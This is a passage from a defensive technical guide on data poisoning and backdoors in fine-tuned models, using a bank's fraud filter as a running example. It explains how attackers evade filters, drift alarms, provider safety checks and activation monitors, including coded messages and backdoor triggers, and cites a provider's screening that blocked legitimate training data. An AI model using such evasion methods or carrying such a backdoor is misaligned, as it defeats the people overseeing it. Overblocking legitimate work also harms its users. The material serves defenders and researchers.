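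*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) shows that an overall score can mislead in a similar task. The researchers fine-tuned two language models to classify security alerts. Before fine-tuning, the models scored about 18 per cent overall, but they never labelled the alerts the attack would target as harmless. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, a model's overall score could rise greatly even though it failed completely on those alerts.

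### Accuracy monitoring and *Poisoned Acoustics*

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, measured the same problem in a system that recognises vehicles by sound. The dataset had about 9,600 recordings from Melbourne road junctions; 84 per cent were of cars and only 2.7 per cent were of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars. Averaged over three training runs, the model then classified 95.7 per cent of unseen trucks as cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

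Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect poisoning because it averages the accuracy for each class, weighted by the class's share of the test data. If a class makes up a share β of the test data, getting every example of it wrong can reduce overall accuracy by at most β. For trucks, the limit is about 2.7 percentage points. Overall accuracy did not fall at all, which suggests that the clean model already recognised trucks poorly or that improvements in other classes hid the loss. Dahme does not give the clean model's accuracy for each class.

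The 48 labels were 0.5 per cent of the dataset but about a quarter of the truck recordings used for training. The result therefore shows how easily an attacker can corrupt a rare class, but it is weaker evidence about common ones.

At the bank, the rare class might be messages that imitate one charity. If 50 of 10,000 test messages do so, misclassifying all of them lowers overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. If the bank reports those 50 separately, a fall from 47 correct answers to 3 is obvious. The AWS guidance recommends comparing each new model with earlier ones on the same test data and looking for degradation in specific areas.

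*Poisoned Acoustics* also has a table that rates seven controls by whether they detect label flipping and backdoors. Dahme supports most of the ratings with argument rather than measurements. He measured overall accuracy and built a tool that stops training when a label file no longer matches its recorded hash, but he reports no detection rates for the statistical checks or visual inspection. One rating also conflicts with his results. The table lists class-by-class accuracy checks as unable to detect backdoors. That is true of a backdoor that doesn't affect inputs without the trigger, but in his backdoor experiment the model misclassified 94.87 per cent of trucks even without the trigger, so a class-by-class check would have revealed the backdoor.

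The table rates hashes and signatures highly, but they would not catch a contractor who submits the wrong label in the first place.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate filter flags more clean records than poisoned ones when poison is rare. If 250 of the bank's 100,000 records are poisoned, a filter that detects 90 per cent of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones would flag 225 poisoned records and about 1,000 clean ones.

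| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 225 | 997.5 | 1,222.5 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 98,752.5 | 98,777.5 |
| Total | 250 | 99,750 | 100,000 |

The filter flags about 1,222 records, and only 18 per cent of them are poisoned. In a month with no attack, it would still flag 1,000. A flag is therefore weak evidence against the sender, and the bank should not close a customer's account because of one.

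If the bank discarded every flagged record, it would lose 1 per cent of its clean data, probably including some of the first reports of new scams. Having people review the flagged records instead would take about three and a half hours at ten seconds each. But if the reviewers did as badly as the annotators in the study that Han and colleagues cite, they would approve about 194 of the 225 poisoned records. With the 25 that the filter missed, 219 would reach the training snapshot. Reviewers should therefore release a flagged record only if they have a positive reason to trust it, such as a matching report from an unrelated customer.

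The 25 poisoned records that pass the filter may also be enough by themselves, since some backdoors have needed only 15.

### Error rates measured in 2025 and 2026

Recent filters sometimes beat the 90 per cent in the example, but mostly in tests on images. Han and colleagues compared each image with 22 verified ones, 20 clean and two poisoned, and removed it if it was more similar to the poisoned images than to the clean ones. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filtered collections of images paired with text. It ranked the pairs by signs such as repeated phrases and mismatched neighbours, then removed those that stood out in several rankings.

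| Study | Test data | Poisoned records found | Clean records removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10), 500 poisoned | 96–100% | 0.6–1.0% |
| Han and colleagues | 100,000 photographs (Tiny ImageNet), 250 poisoned | 50% | 0.06% |
| Li and colleagues | 19 attacks on image-text data | 98.4% on average | 5.4% on average |
| Furukawa and Oprea, best detector | 5,040 clean mathematics records, 100 poisoned | 39% | About 1% |
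| Furukawa and Oprea, language-model judge | The same records | 4% | About 5% |

The percentages of clean records removed are calculated from the studies' counts, except for the average that Li and colleagues report.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, 35 to 51 per cent of the images removed were clean. Poison was four times as common in those tests as in the bank's example. At the bank's rate of poisoning, the same error rates would mean that roughly 70 to 80 per cent of flagged records were clean.

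The Tiny ImageNet test matched the bank's proportions. The filter missed 124 of the 250 poisoned images but still reduced the attack's success rate from 30 to 10 per cent. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the same method reduced success rates from 90–94 per cent to 13–46 per cent. The method needs confirmed examples of the poison, so a bank that had never caught an attack could not use it.

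A high detection rate does not guarantee a safe model, because the number of poisoned records left behind matters more than the share removed, as Souly and colleagues found. In one attack that Li and colleagues tested, their filter removed 91 per cent of the poison. In a separate test with only the detected poison removed, the attack still succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent when all of it was removed. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports a filter that usually removed over 98 per cent of poisoned recordings and at most 8 per cent of clean ones. In one test, removing 99 per cent still left 54 poisoned recordings, and a few dozen were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply. The model's ordinary accuracy stayed at about 95 per cent.

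Li and colleagues also ran their filter on clean data. It removed 5 to 10 per cent of the data in single-source collections and 20 per cent in a mixed-source collection. The bank mixes three sources, so a similar filter might discard 20,000 good records in a quiet month. Their method also missed one attack at every poisoning level tested below 5 per cent, and the bank's example has 0.25 per cent.

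### Attackers who adapt

The 90 per cent detection rate describes how the filter performed on a particular set of attacks, but the base-rate calculation treats it as fixed. An attacker who can test records against the filter, or against a similar one, will submit only those that pass. The filter may then catch almost none of the 250 records.

One attacker's records often share a pattern, so a filter that misses one may miss almost all of them. Two filters that each catch 90 per cent of poisoned records may together catch less than 99 per cent, because the second may miss the same records as the first.

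Li and colleagues tested their filter against attackers who had full knowledge of it. For one backdoor, the share of poisoned examples the filter caught fell from 100 to about 13 per cent, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from about 2 to 16 per cent. At that detection rate, the filter would miss 218 of the bank's 250 poisoned records. For another backdoor, detection fell to 1 per cent, but the changes made to evade the filter also cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87 to 8 per cent. Filters can therefore be useful even when attackers evade them, if evasion makes the poison less effective.

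Keeping the filter's scores and decisions private slows an attacker's attempts to adapt, but the attacker might still build a similar filter to practise on. The bank should therefore test its filter with planted records that its staff have tried to disguise, and use the lower detection rate when it plans other controls.

### Sudden and gradual change

The NSA and its partner agencies say that gradual changes in data are more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to mean that someone is trying to compromise the model. They give no measurements to support this rule, and an attacker can choose how quickly to submit records.

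Suppose a fraudster controls enough accounts to submit 250 scams with the opinion "legitimate". If he sends them all on one day, the share of such opinions rises from 20 to almost 29 per cent, and the distribution test gives a z of about 10. If he spreads them over a 30-day month, at about eight a day, the daily share rises to only 20.3 per cent, and the z of about 0.4 is indistinguishable from chance. All 250 records still reach the same training snapshot.

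A more ambitious attacker could exploit the bank's choice of comparison. Suppose the bank raises an alarm when the monthly share of "legitimate" opinions differs from the previous month's by more than one percentage point. An attacker with many accounts could raise the share by half a point each month, taking it from 20 to 26 per cent in a year without triggering the alarm. If the bank compared every month with a fixed reference period, the alarm would sound in the third month, although genuine changes in fraud would eventually trigger it too.

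The rule can also flag honest data. The agencies' examples of drift include a supplier that switches a measurement from miles to kilometres, and a merger that changes how staff use a system. Either could change the data suddenly, and a new scam can do the same to the bank's reports.

The speed of a change helps the bank decide how urgently to investigate, but identifying the cause takes other evidence, such as which senders account for the change. If a new kind of parcel message is genuine, it will probably appear in reports from long-standing customers, in the partner's feed and in the messages given to contractors. If it comes almost entirely from 84 recently opened accounts, the bank has good reason to keep those records in quarantine, however slowly they arrived.

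## What changes when customers upload data for fine-tuning?

So far the bank has run its own ingestion API, but it may also be a customer of someone else's. Some models can be fine-tuned only on a provider's servers. To fine-tune one, the bank would upload its monthly snapshot of 100,000 approved records. The provider would train a version of its model on them, and the bank would send its customers' messages to that version for checking.

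When a customer uploads data for fine-tuning, all the records in the training run come from that customer, so the provider can't limit each sender's share of the data or look for matching reports from unrelated senders. The provider also seldom knows enough about the customer's work to judge whether a label is correct.

### Two threats

The customer may be the victim. For example, someone who has a bank's API key, or who can write to the storage where the bank keeps its fine-tuning file, could alter the data so that the bank's fraud filter lets scams through. This would harm the bank and the people who rely on its filter.

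The customer may also be the attacker. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for weapon-making instructions. A hostile contributor can upload data meant to weaken those safeguards because it wants to use the changed model itself.

Strong authentication helps a great deal against the first threat because it keeps other people out of the bank's account. It does little against the second, because the hostile customer logs in with its own credential and is authorised to train on its own file. Here authentication only lets the provider hold the customer accountable, which matters less if a customer whose account is closed can easily open another. According to Microsoft's Foundry guide, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer needs an Azure subscription, which is free to create, and a suitable role.

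OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages and restricting access by past use. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, an organisation must also have used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days to start a new job. The remaining customers will lose access on 6 January 2027, although their existing models will work until OpenAI retires the underlying ones. An attacker can therefore no longer sign up as a new customer, and would have to be an active customer already or take over the account of one. The rules don't establish who a customer is.

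Limiting the number of records would not stop a hostile customer. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which ten examples, mixed with harmless data, were enough to make a model answer harmful requests. Ten is also the minimum that OpenAI and Microsoft accept.

### From upload to release

The customer uploads a file. Microsoft checks that it has one JSON record per line, uses the right text encoding and is smaller than 512 MB. These checks catch accidental errors but don't examine the content. The service then stores the file under an identifier.

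Next, the customer requests a training job. In Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job*, the request names a base model and gives the training file's identifier, not the data itself. The provider must therefore check that the file belongs to the customer, just as the bank's API must check who owns a report before accepting a correction. Without this check, a customer could train a model on another company's file and recover some of its contents. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* warns that fine-tuned models can repeat parts of their training data. Some services also let a customer start from a model it has already fine-tuned, so the model's identifier needs the same check.

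The provider then screens the dataset, usually by running a classifier over the records and rejecting the dataset if the classifier flags too much of it, as *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes. Microsoft's page *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* (2025) lists four categories of content: violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the data exceeds a set severity level, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. Customers can't change the thresholds.

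Such screening can block legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that Microsoft's service had refused a file because of 70 violent examples, which her organisation needed to build a classifier. The bank could have the same problem, because the filter has to learn from scams that contain threats of violence or sexual blackmail.

OpenAI's guide describes a check on the finished model but doesn't mention one on the training file. However, users of the OpenAI community forum reported in 2025 that the company had rejected training files as unsafe, in one case after the file had passed OpenAI's public moderation tool. If OpenAI checks uploads differently from the public tool, an attacker can't rely on that tool to predict whether a file will be accepted.

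If the file passes, the provider trains the model, which can take minutes or hours, and then evaluates the result. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, as it stood in June 2026, lists 13 categories it tests, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if its test answers miss the pass threshold for any category. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and checks them for the same four kinds of content it looks for in the file. Its 2026 documentation still describes a safety evaluation of each fine-tuned model.

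Safety evaluation results can change when a provider adjusts its tests. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that a fine-tuned model had passed the evaluation, but a later run with the same dataset and settings produced a model that failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

Both companies tell customers which categories failed. This helps honest customers repair their data, but it can also help an attacker adjust poisoned data until it passes. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its safety checks, so repeated attempts cost little. A provider can limit how many failed jobs an account may submit before a person reviews them.

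The last step is release, when the customer deploys the model for its software to use. Customers can also deploy checkpoints, which are versions of the partly trained model saved during training. A provider has to evaluate these as well, or an attacker could stop training early and use an untested version. Microsoft says that when a customer pauses a job, the checkpoint can be deployed only after the safety evaluations.

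### Isolation between customers

In the bank's own system, one fraudster's records can affect a filter that serves 20,000 people. Fine-tuning services avoid this by giving each customer a separate model. Microsoft says that only the customer whose data produced a fine-tuned model can use it, and that other customers can't see the training data. The company also says it doesn't train general models on that data without permission. AWS likewise creates a private copy of the model for each customer. A hostile customer can therefore damage its own model without changing the bank's.

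The training method can reduce the resources needed for this separation. Microsoft trains only an adapter for each fine-tuned model, so many customers can share one original model while Microsoft keeps their adapters separate.

Some cloud providers also isolate customer data from the companies that made the models. AWS's Bedrock service offers models from several developers and runs them in accounts that those developers can't access. Microsoft gives a similar assurance about OpenAI's models.

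Customers can weaken the isolation themselves. Microsoft lets them copy checkpoints between subscriptions, and OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists endpoints that create and delete permissions on a checkpoint. These operations need strict access controls, because a thief could use them to copy the bank's filter and practise against the copy. Customers also share the software that reads their files, which was the weak point in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A provider should therefore process each upload in an environment with no access to other customers' data.

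Privacy protections leave investigators with less evidence. Microsoft records only whether a fine-tuned model is deployable, and AWS does not keep training data after the job. If an attacker tests small variations of a dataset through several accounts, a provider with these rules has little to compare. A customer that later suspects poisoning must rely on its own copy of the file.

### When someone alters a customer's data

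An attacker may not need the customer's key for the fine-tuning API to poison a model. On Bedrock, the training job downloads its data from the customer's storage, as AWS's *Model customization access and security* explains, so anyone who can write to that storage can change what the model learns. AWS recommends a private network that keeps the data off the public internet. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* extends this recommendation to the storage that holds evaluation data, which an attacker could alter to hide the damage.

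A private network does not stop an intruder who is already inside it. The bank's locked snapshots and hash checks still help if they cover the copy the training job downloads.

Separating the permissions to train and release a model gives the bank another chance to notice a poisoned one. On Microsoft's service, a Foundry User may train a model, but only an owner may deploy it. If a thief steals a data scientist's credential and trains a poisoned filter, the filter stays out of use until an owner releases it. A company loses this protection if it creates a custom role that combines both permissions, or if an owner turns on automatic deployment, which puts a model into service as soon as training succeeds.

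AWS's encryption settings can create a similar division. The bank can encrypt its model with a key it manages, and give the program that checks messages permission to decrypt the model but not to create a new one. A thief who takes over that program can query the filter but not train a replacement. The bank can also stop a poisoned model quickly by withdrawing Bedrock's access to the key, which makes the model unusable.

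The provider's safety checks are of little use here. Suppose a thief teaches the bank's filter to label any message containing "ref. blue heron" as legitimate. The filter still produces no hate, violence or illegal advice, so it could pass OpenAI's checks in all 13 categories. The bank has to test the model on its own messages before release, though such a test may miss a trigger the bank doesn't know about. It should also start each month from the provider's original model, because fine-tuning last month's version again could preserve a backdoor even if the new file is clean.

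The main controls therefore divide as follows.

| Control | Someone alters a customer's data | A customer attacks the provider's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Strong authentication | Makes theft of the account harder | Identifies the account |
| Ownership check on files | Keeps other customers away from the file | No effect, because the customer owns the file |
| Locked storage and hashes | Prevents or reveals changes after approval | No effect |
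| Separate training and release roles | Require a second credential | No effect, because the customer controls both |
| Screening of the dataset for harmful content | Misses ordinary-looking poison | Stops openly harmful data |
| Safety evaluation of the model | Misses errors in the customer's own task | Stops models that readily give harmful answers |

Against a hostile customer, the provider depends mainly on authorisation and input validation. Screening records one at a time can miss harm that arises from the dataset as a whole.

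### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues tested whether a language model could investigate a fine-tuning job much as a human analyst would. Their auditing agent receives the training dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one. It can read individual records, request a summary of the whole file, ask both models the same question, write short programs and run a set of 330 harmful requests. After about 20 steps, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

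With access to both models, the agent can see what training changed. If the original refuses a request and the fine-tuned version answers it, the difference probably comes from the customer's data. The agent can use the dataset to decide what to ask, which matters because many of the attacked models behaved well on ordinary safety tests and gave harmful answers only to requests in a particular form. When the agent found signs of such a form in the records, it could rewrite its test requests to match.

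The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits on eight attacks from earlier work, including backdoors and messages in code, and on five benign models. The benign datasets included general instructions, questions about proteins and text in Kashmiri. All eight attack datasets had passed ordinary content moderation. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign models per set.

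| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Dataset only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Dataset and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Dataset, both models and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus file summaries and programming | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The best result, 56.2 per cent, corresponds to about 90 of the 160 audits of attacks. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is one audit in 100. With all the tools, the detection threshold was a score of 9, and avoiding that one false alarm would have required a threshold of 10, which few of the attacks reached. Five benign models are also a small sample of what honest customers upload, so a provider would need to measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic.

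Even if the rates held, most flagged jobs would come from honest customers. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are hostile. The agent would flag five or six of them and about 100 honest jobs. Some of the flags on honest jobs could still be useful. The Kashmiri model, for example, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent.

Scores also varied between audits of the same model. If each audit has a 56 per cent chance of detecting an attack, and the provider audits each submission independently, an attacker who submits it three times will get through at least once in about 82 per cent of cases. The provider can prevent this by holding all of an account's jobs after one high score. It can also make use of the variation by running several audits. When Egler and colleagues had a lead auditor review the findings of ten separate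 audits, using only the dataset and both models, detection with no false alarms rose from 5.6 to 49.4 per cent. That approach needs at least ten times as many audits for each job.

The agent detected every attack at least some of the time. It did worst on one whose dataset contained no hint of the attack's purpose. The researchers tried to distract the agent with misleading material and failed, but they expect a skilled attacker might succeed, for instance by including text that persuades the agent to ignore what it finds. They also say attackers could still evade detection frequently. Using the agent to check models before release would make an attack less reliable but would not rule it out.

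### Harmless records that weaken safeguards

Some customers weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Content filters don't catch the records responsible because they contain nothing harmful.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the models' activations, the internal numbers a model calculates as it processes text. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but its general tendency to comply had changed.

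Their filter measures how much each training record adds to that tendency. It starts with a small set of harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complies and one that refuses, and calculates

compliance direction = average activations for complying − average activations for refusing

A language model processes text in layers, and the calculation gives a different direction for each. DataShield chooses the layer where answers that comply are easiest to tell apart from answers that refuse. It then scores every training record by how far the record shifts the model along that layer's compliance direction, and removes the highest-scoring records before training.

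The researchers tested the method on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They report that training on high-scoring records weakened the models' safety considerably, while training on low-scoring ones preserved it. Open-ended questions were more likely to weaken safety, and risky records tended to have longer answers. The bank's records, which end in a one-word label, may therefore be less risky than a customer-service company's long replies, although the study didn't test a fraud filter.

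A provider could run this check before spending money on training, without building a trial model for each dataset. Only someone with access to the activations can use it, which rules out most customers of a closed model. The filter also removes legitimate, possibly useful records, so a provider would have to measure how much worse the customer's model becomes at its intended task. Results on honest datasets don't show how well the filter would catch records that a customer designed to score low.

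### Monitoring a model in use

A provider can keep checking a fine-tuned model after release because the model runs on the provider's servers. Microsoft checks requests and answers for harmful content and signs of repeated abuse, and its staff may review flagged samples. Text filters can miss harmful messages when a customer has trained the model to communicate in a secret code, because the coded messages can look innocent.

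*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* proposes a monitor that reads activations instead. Its main component is a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the model's activations at the end of a request into a probability that the request is harmful. The researchers trained probes on several fine-tuned models, then tested them on seven attacks that used codes, including kinds absent from the training data, and on a range of benign models.

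The probes detected over 99 per cent of the harmful requests, with what the researchers call low to moderate false-alarm rates. They outperformed both a separate language model that inspected the requests and the fine-tuned model when it was asked to inspect its own requests. The fine-tuned model's weaker result is unsurprising, because a hostile customer can train a model to judge itself poorly. A probe also adds very little computing time to each request.

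The researchers tested the probes only on attacks that use codes, not on other ways of hiding information in a model's answers. They also found signs of harmfulness spread across at least 100 independent directions in the activations. A single probe reads only one direction, so it may miss harmful requests that show up in the others.

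## How can accepted data be traced and removed?

Some poisoned records will pass every check, and the bank may learn about them only after training a model on them. It then has to find the suspect records, work out which models it trained on them and replace those models. It can do this only if it saved the right evidence when the records arrived.

### Hashes, signatures, manifests and logs

The hash that the bank stores with each approval shows whether the record has changed since approval, because in practice nobody can find two different records with the same hash. However, an intruder who can edit both the record and the stored hash can make them match again. If the bank also signs the hash, the intruder would need the bank's private key to sign a new one.

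The snapshot builder can write and sign a manifest, a short file that gives the snapshot's version number, the number of records and one hash that covers them all. The bank could sign all 100,000 records separately, but those signatures would not show whether any records were missing.

That one hash often comes from a Merkle tree. The builder hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. For four records, with H as the hash function and h₁ to h₄ as the records' hashes, the calculation is

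h₁₂ = H(h₁ + h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ + h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ + h₃₄)

where + means joining two hashes end to end. If someone changes the label in the third record, h₃, h₃₄ and the root all change, while h₁, h₂ and h₁₂ stay the same. A tree for 100,000 records has 17 levels above the records, so one altered label changes 18 hashes. If the bank has kept the original tree, it can start at the root and follow the mismatches down to the altered record.

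The bank also needs to know which manifest it signed first, in case someone steals the builder's key and signs a replacement. An append-only log can store this history. Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. An intruder who controls the log server could recalculate them all, so the bank can send the latest hash to its auditor every day. The intruder's recalculated hash would not match the auditor's copy.

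### One altered label

Suppose an intruder gains write access to the storage for April's snapshot after the builder has signed the manifest. He changes one label from "fraudulent" to "legitimate", which changes the record's hash and the root. Which check fails depends on what else he can alter.

| What the intruder does | What fails |
|---|---|
| Changes only the label | The recalculated root differs from the root in the manifest, although the manifest's signature is still valid |
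| Also puts the new root in the manifest | The manifest's signature |
| Also signs the manifest with his own key | The check that the signature belongs to the snapshot builder |
| Signs it with the builder's stolen key instead | The comparison with the original manifest's hash in the log |
| Also rewrites the log | The comparison with the auditor's copy |

The program that starts training runs should make these checks and refuse to start the job if any of them fails. The job must read the same locked copy that the program checked. Otherwise, an intruder could swap the files between the check and the first batch.

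If the bank replaces a poisoned snapshot, the old manifest's signature will still verify, so an intruder who can edit the scheduler's settings could point a training job at the old version. The program that starts the runs therefore needs a list of withdrawn snapshots as well as the builder's public key.

### What the ingestion log should record

An ingestion log has to let investigators find everything that came from one sender, including records that other people or programs have changed since.

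| Fields | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Record identifier, version and hash | Identify the exact contents the bank received |
| Account, credential and session identifiers | Find everything sent with a stolen password, key or login |
| Time, device and internet address | Narrow down the period and find related accounts |
| Author of each field | Separate the person who sent a message from the contractor who labelled it |
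| Parent records | Find corrections, altered copies and merged duplicates |
| Claimed origin | Find records from one poisoned website that arrived through several senders |
| Check results, rule versions and approver | Explain how the record passed |
| Snapshot versions | Show which training runs used the record |

Each training run needs its own entry, with the snapshot version, starting model, code version, settings, random seed and the identifier of the finished model. Investigators can then trace a sender's records to the snapshots that contain them and to the models trained on those snapshots. They should also search for models that started from those models, because further fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor.

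Merged duplicates are easy to overlook. If the log names only the first customer who reported a message, and her account turns out to be stolen, removing her records will discard a message that hundreds of other people may also have reported.

An append-only log makes it harder to delete personal data. The bank can keep the text of each message in a separate store and put only its hash in the log. Someone could still work out a short field, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number. To prevent this, the bank can add a random value to the text before hashing and store that value with the text. After the bank deletes both, the hash left in the log reveals nothing useful.

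### Official guidance and EU law

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies published guidance on AI data security that covers most of these measures. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, the guidance is for defence companies, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies encourage these organisations to follow it but don't require them to.

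The NSA and its partners ask organisations to record where data came from and the path it followed through the AI system. They recommend a signed, append-only database of changes, so that no single person or organisation can alter data without detection. They say that whoever produces the original data should sign it, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. For example, if an engineer permanently crops an image, the new version becomes a separate entry with a note of the change. The agencies also recommend signature methods that quantum computers are not expected to break, which matters if a signature must remain trustworthy for many years.

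Before accepting a dataset, an organisation should check it for malicious or inaccurate material and sign it on arrival. The signature records what the organisation received, so investigators can later tell a supplier's error from a change made inside the organisation. The organisation should also verify the database's certificate whenever a training run opens the database. If the check fails, the agencies say to abort the run and audit the whole database for changes. Correcting only the first altered label and restarting would leave any others in place.

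The agencies advise against storing suspicious data, which fits poorly with a quarantine store. But if the bank deletes a suspicious record immediately, it loses evidence about the sender and an example for testing its filters. It could keep such records in a separate archive that no training job can read.

The guidance also describes split-view poisoning, an attack that hashes can stop. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, so each user downloads the images separately. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its images. The NSA reports that buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset of 700 million images. If the publisher of the list includes a hash of each original image, users can discard any download that doesn't match.

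The other recommendations cover encryption, access controls, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. The agencies also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. A supplier that hasn't noticed an attack could still honestly sign such a certificate.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their security measures must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning attacks. The Act lets companies choose their methods, so it doesn't specifically require hashes or a signed log.

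This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the duty would probably not cover the bank's filter, but it would cover a model that scores the bank's loan applicants.

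### Checking data as it reaches the GPU

To verify a hash, a computer has to read all the data, which can take a long time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte language model. At that speed, the bank's 100,000 messages, perhaps 50 megabytes, would take less than a fifth of a second. A terabyte would take about 50 minutes, so a company with that much data might be tempted to check it only occasionally.

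Sentry hashes models and datasets on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training, and checks them as they load into GPU memory. This also suits systems that copy data straight from storage to the GPU, because the central processor (CPU) never handles that data and so cannot hash it.

Training jobs usually shuffle their records and often mix records from several suppliers. This is awkward for a Merkle tree, because the same records in a different order give a different root. Sentry uses a lattice hash for datasets, which adds the records' hashes together:

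dataset hash = h(record 1) + h(record 2) + ... + h(record n)

Each record's hash is a list of numbers. The program adds these lists position by position, keeping only the last 16 bits of each sum. The order of the records doesn't affect the total, so Sentry can keep a running total for each supplier as shuffled records arrive, then compare the final total with the one the supplier signed. If someone removes a record, the program can subtract its hash from the total without rereading the rest of the dataset.

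Gan and Ghodsi tested this on 50,000 small photographs and about 40,000 short texts, with each dataset split among 16 suppliers. With batches of 32 records, authentication took 13 per cent of loading and preparation time for the photographs and 5 per cent for the texts. When an ordinary processor did the hashing, these shares rose to 41 and 76 per cent. Verifying signatures from 128 suppliers took about an eighth of a second. The tests used only NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model had 1.6 billion parameters, so they don't establish the overhead for today's largest systems.

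Sentry is designed to detect changes an attacker makes to data in transit, on a hosting platform or in the user's own storage. It assumes that the people who sign and verify the data are secure and that the key-management system works. Its threat model therefore excludes an attacker who labels messages through a contractor's stolen account.

The dataset totals are complete only after the training job has processed every batch. By the time a check fails, the model has already learned from the altered data, and the bank would have to discard it. As Gan and Ghodsi describe the design, an image's hash covers its pixels, while the label is stored beside it. An intruder could apparently flip the label without changing the total, so the bank would need to hash the text and the label together.

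The totals are also only 64 bytes long, whereas Lewi and colleagues, who formalised the lattice hash at Facebook in 2019, proposed 2,048 bytes. A shorter total makes it easier for an attacker who can try many different records to find a false set with the same total.

### Recovery from a stolen contractor account

Suppose malware on a contractor's laptop copies his session token, and a thief uses it to submit labels. The bank discovers the theft on 15 May. The contractor labels about 20 messages a day, and a model trained on April's snapshot is already in service.

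The bank first ends all the contractor's sessions and disables his account. It also removes every security key registered to the account, in case the thief added one. It pauses the snapshot builder and any training that uses his labels, but doesn't delete anything yet.

The log shows an unfamiliar device using the account from 11 April. The thief may have worked through the contractor's own laptop before then, so the bank searches for the account's labels from 1 April, when the contractor first used that laptop. It finds 600 in April's snapshot and 300 submitted in May. The bank also searches for other accounts that the unfamiliar device has used.

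Meanwhile, the bank has to decide what to do with April's model. It can go back to March's, which it kept for this purpose, but that model wasn't trained on scams that appeared in April. Or it can run both and hold any message that either classifies as fraudulent. If the thief has caused April's model to pass certain scams, March's may still catch them, but the bank will hold more genuine messages while both are running.

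Rebuilding the snapshot is fairly easy because the bank chose the messages and only the labels are in doubt. Other contractors can relabel the 600 messages in about 100 minutes, at ten seconds each. The builder then creates a second version of April's snapshot, with a signed manifest that refers to the first version and lists the changed labels. The first version stays locked as evidence, and the bank adds it to the list of withdrawn snapshots.

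Comparing the new labels with the old ones may also reveal what the thief wanted. Suppose they differ on 15 messages. This alone proves little, because honest contractors sometimes disagree. But if six of the 15 imitate the same charity, and the stolen account marked all six "legitimate", the bank has a likely target to investigate. The bank should also repeat any checks on May's records that relied on April's model, since that model, if poisoned, may have approved more poisoned records.

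The bank now fine-tunes the provider's original model on the corrected snapshot, using the same code and settings as before. Results can vary between random seeds, so it trains three models on each version of the snapshot and compares the two groups. It reports results separately for the test messages that imitate the charity.

The two groups may score the same. If 300 messages in the snapshot imitate the charity, six mislabelled ones are only 2 per cent and might have had no measurable effect. The bank should still replace April's model, because the test set may not contain the trigger for a backdoor.

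Real traffic can be more informative than the test set, because a fraudster has to send messages containing the trigger to use a backdoor. The bank can run the old and new models on every message customers have received since April's model went into service, then have staff read the messages on which the models disagree. These may include messages containing the trigger, in which case the bank can warn the customers who received them.

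### Why deleting records does not repair the model

The bank has to retrain the model because each record changed the model's parameters during training, and those changes remain after the bank deletes the file.

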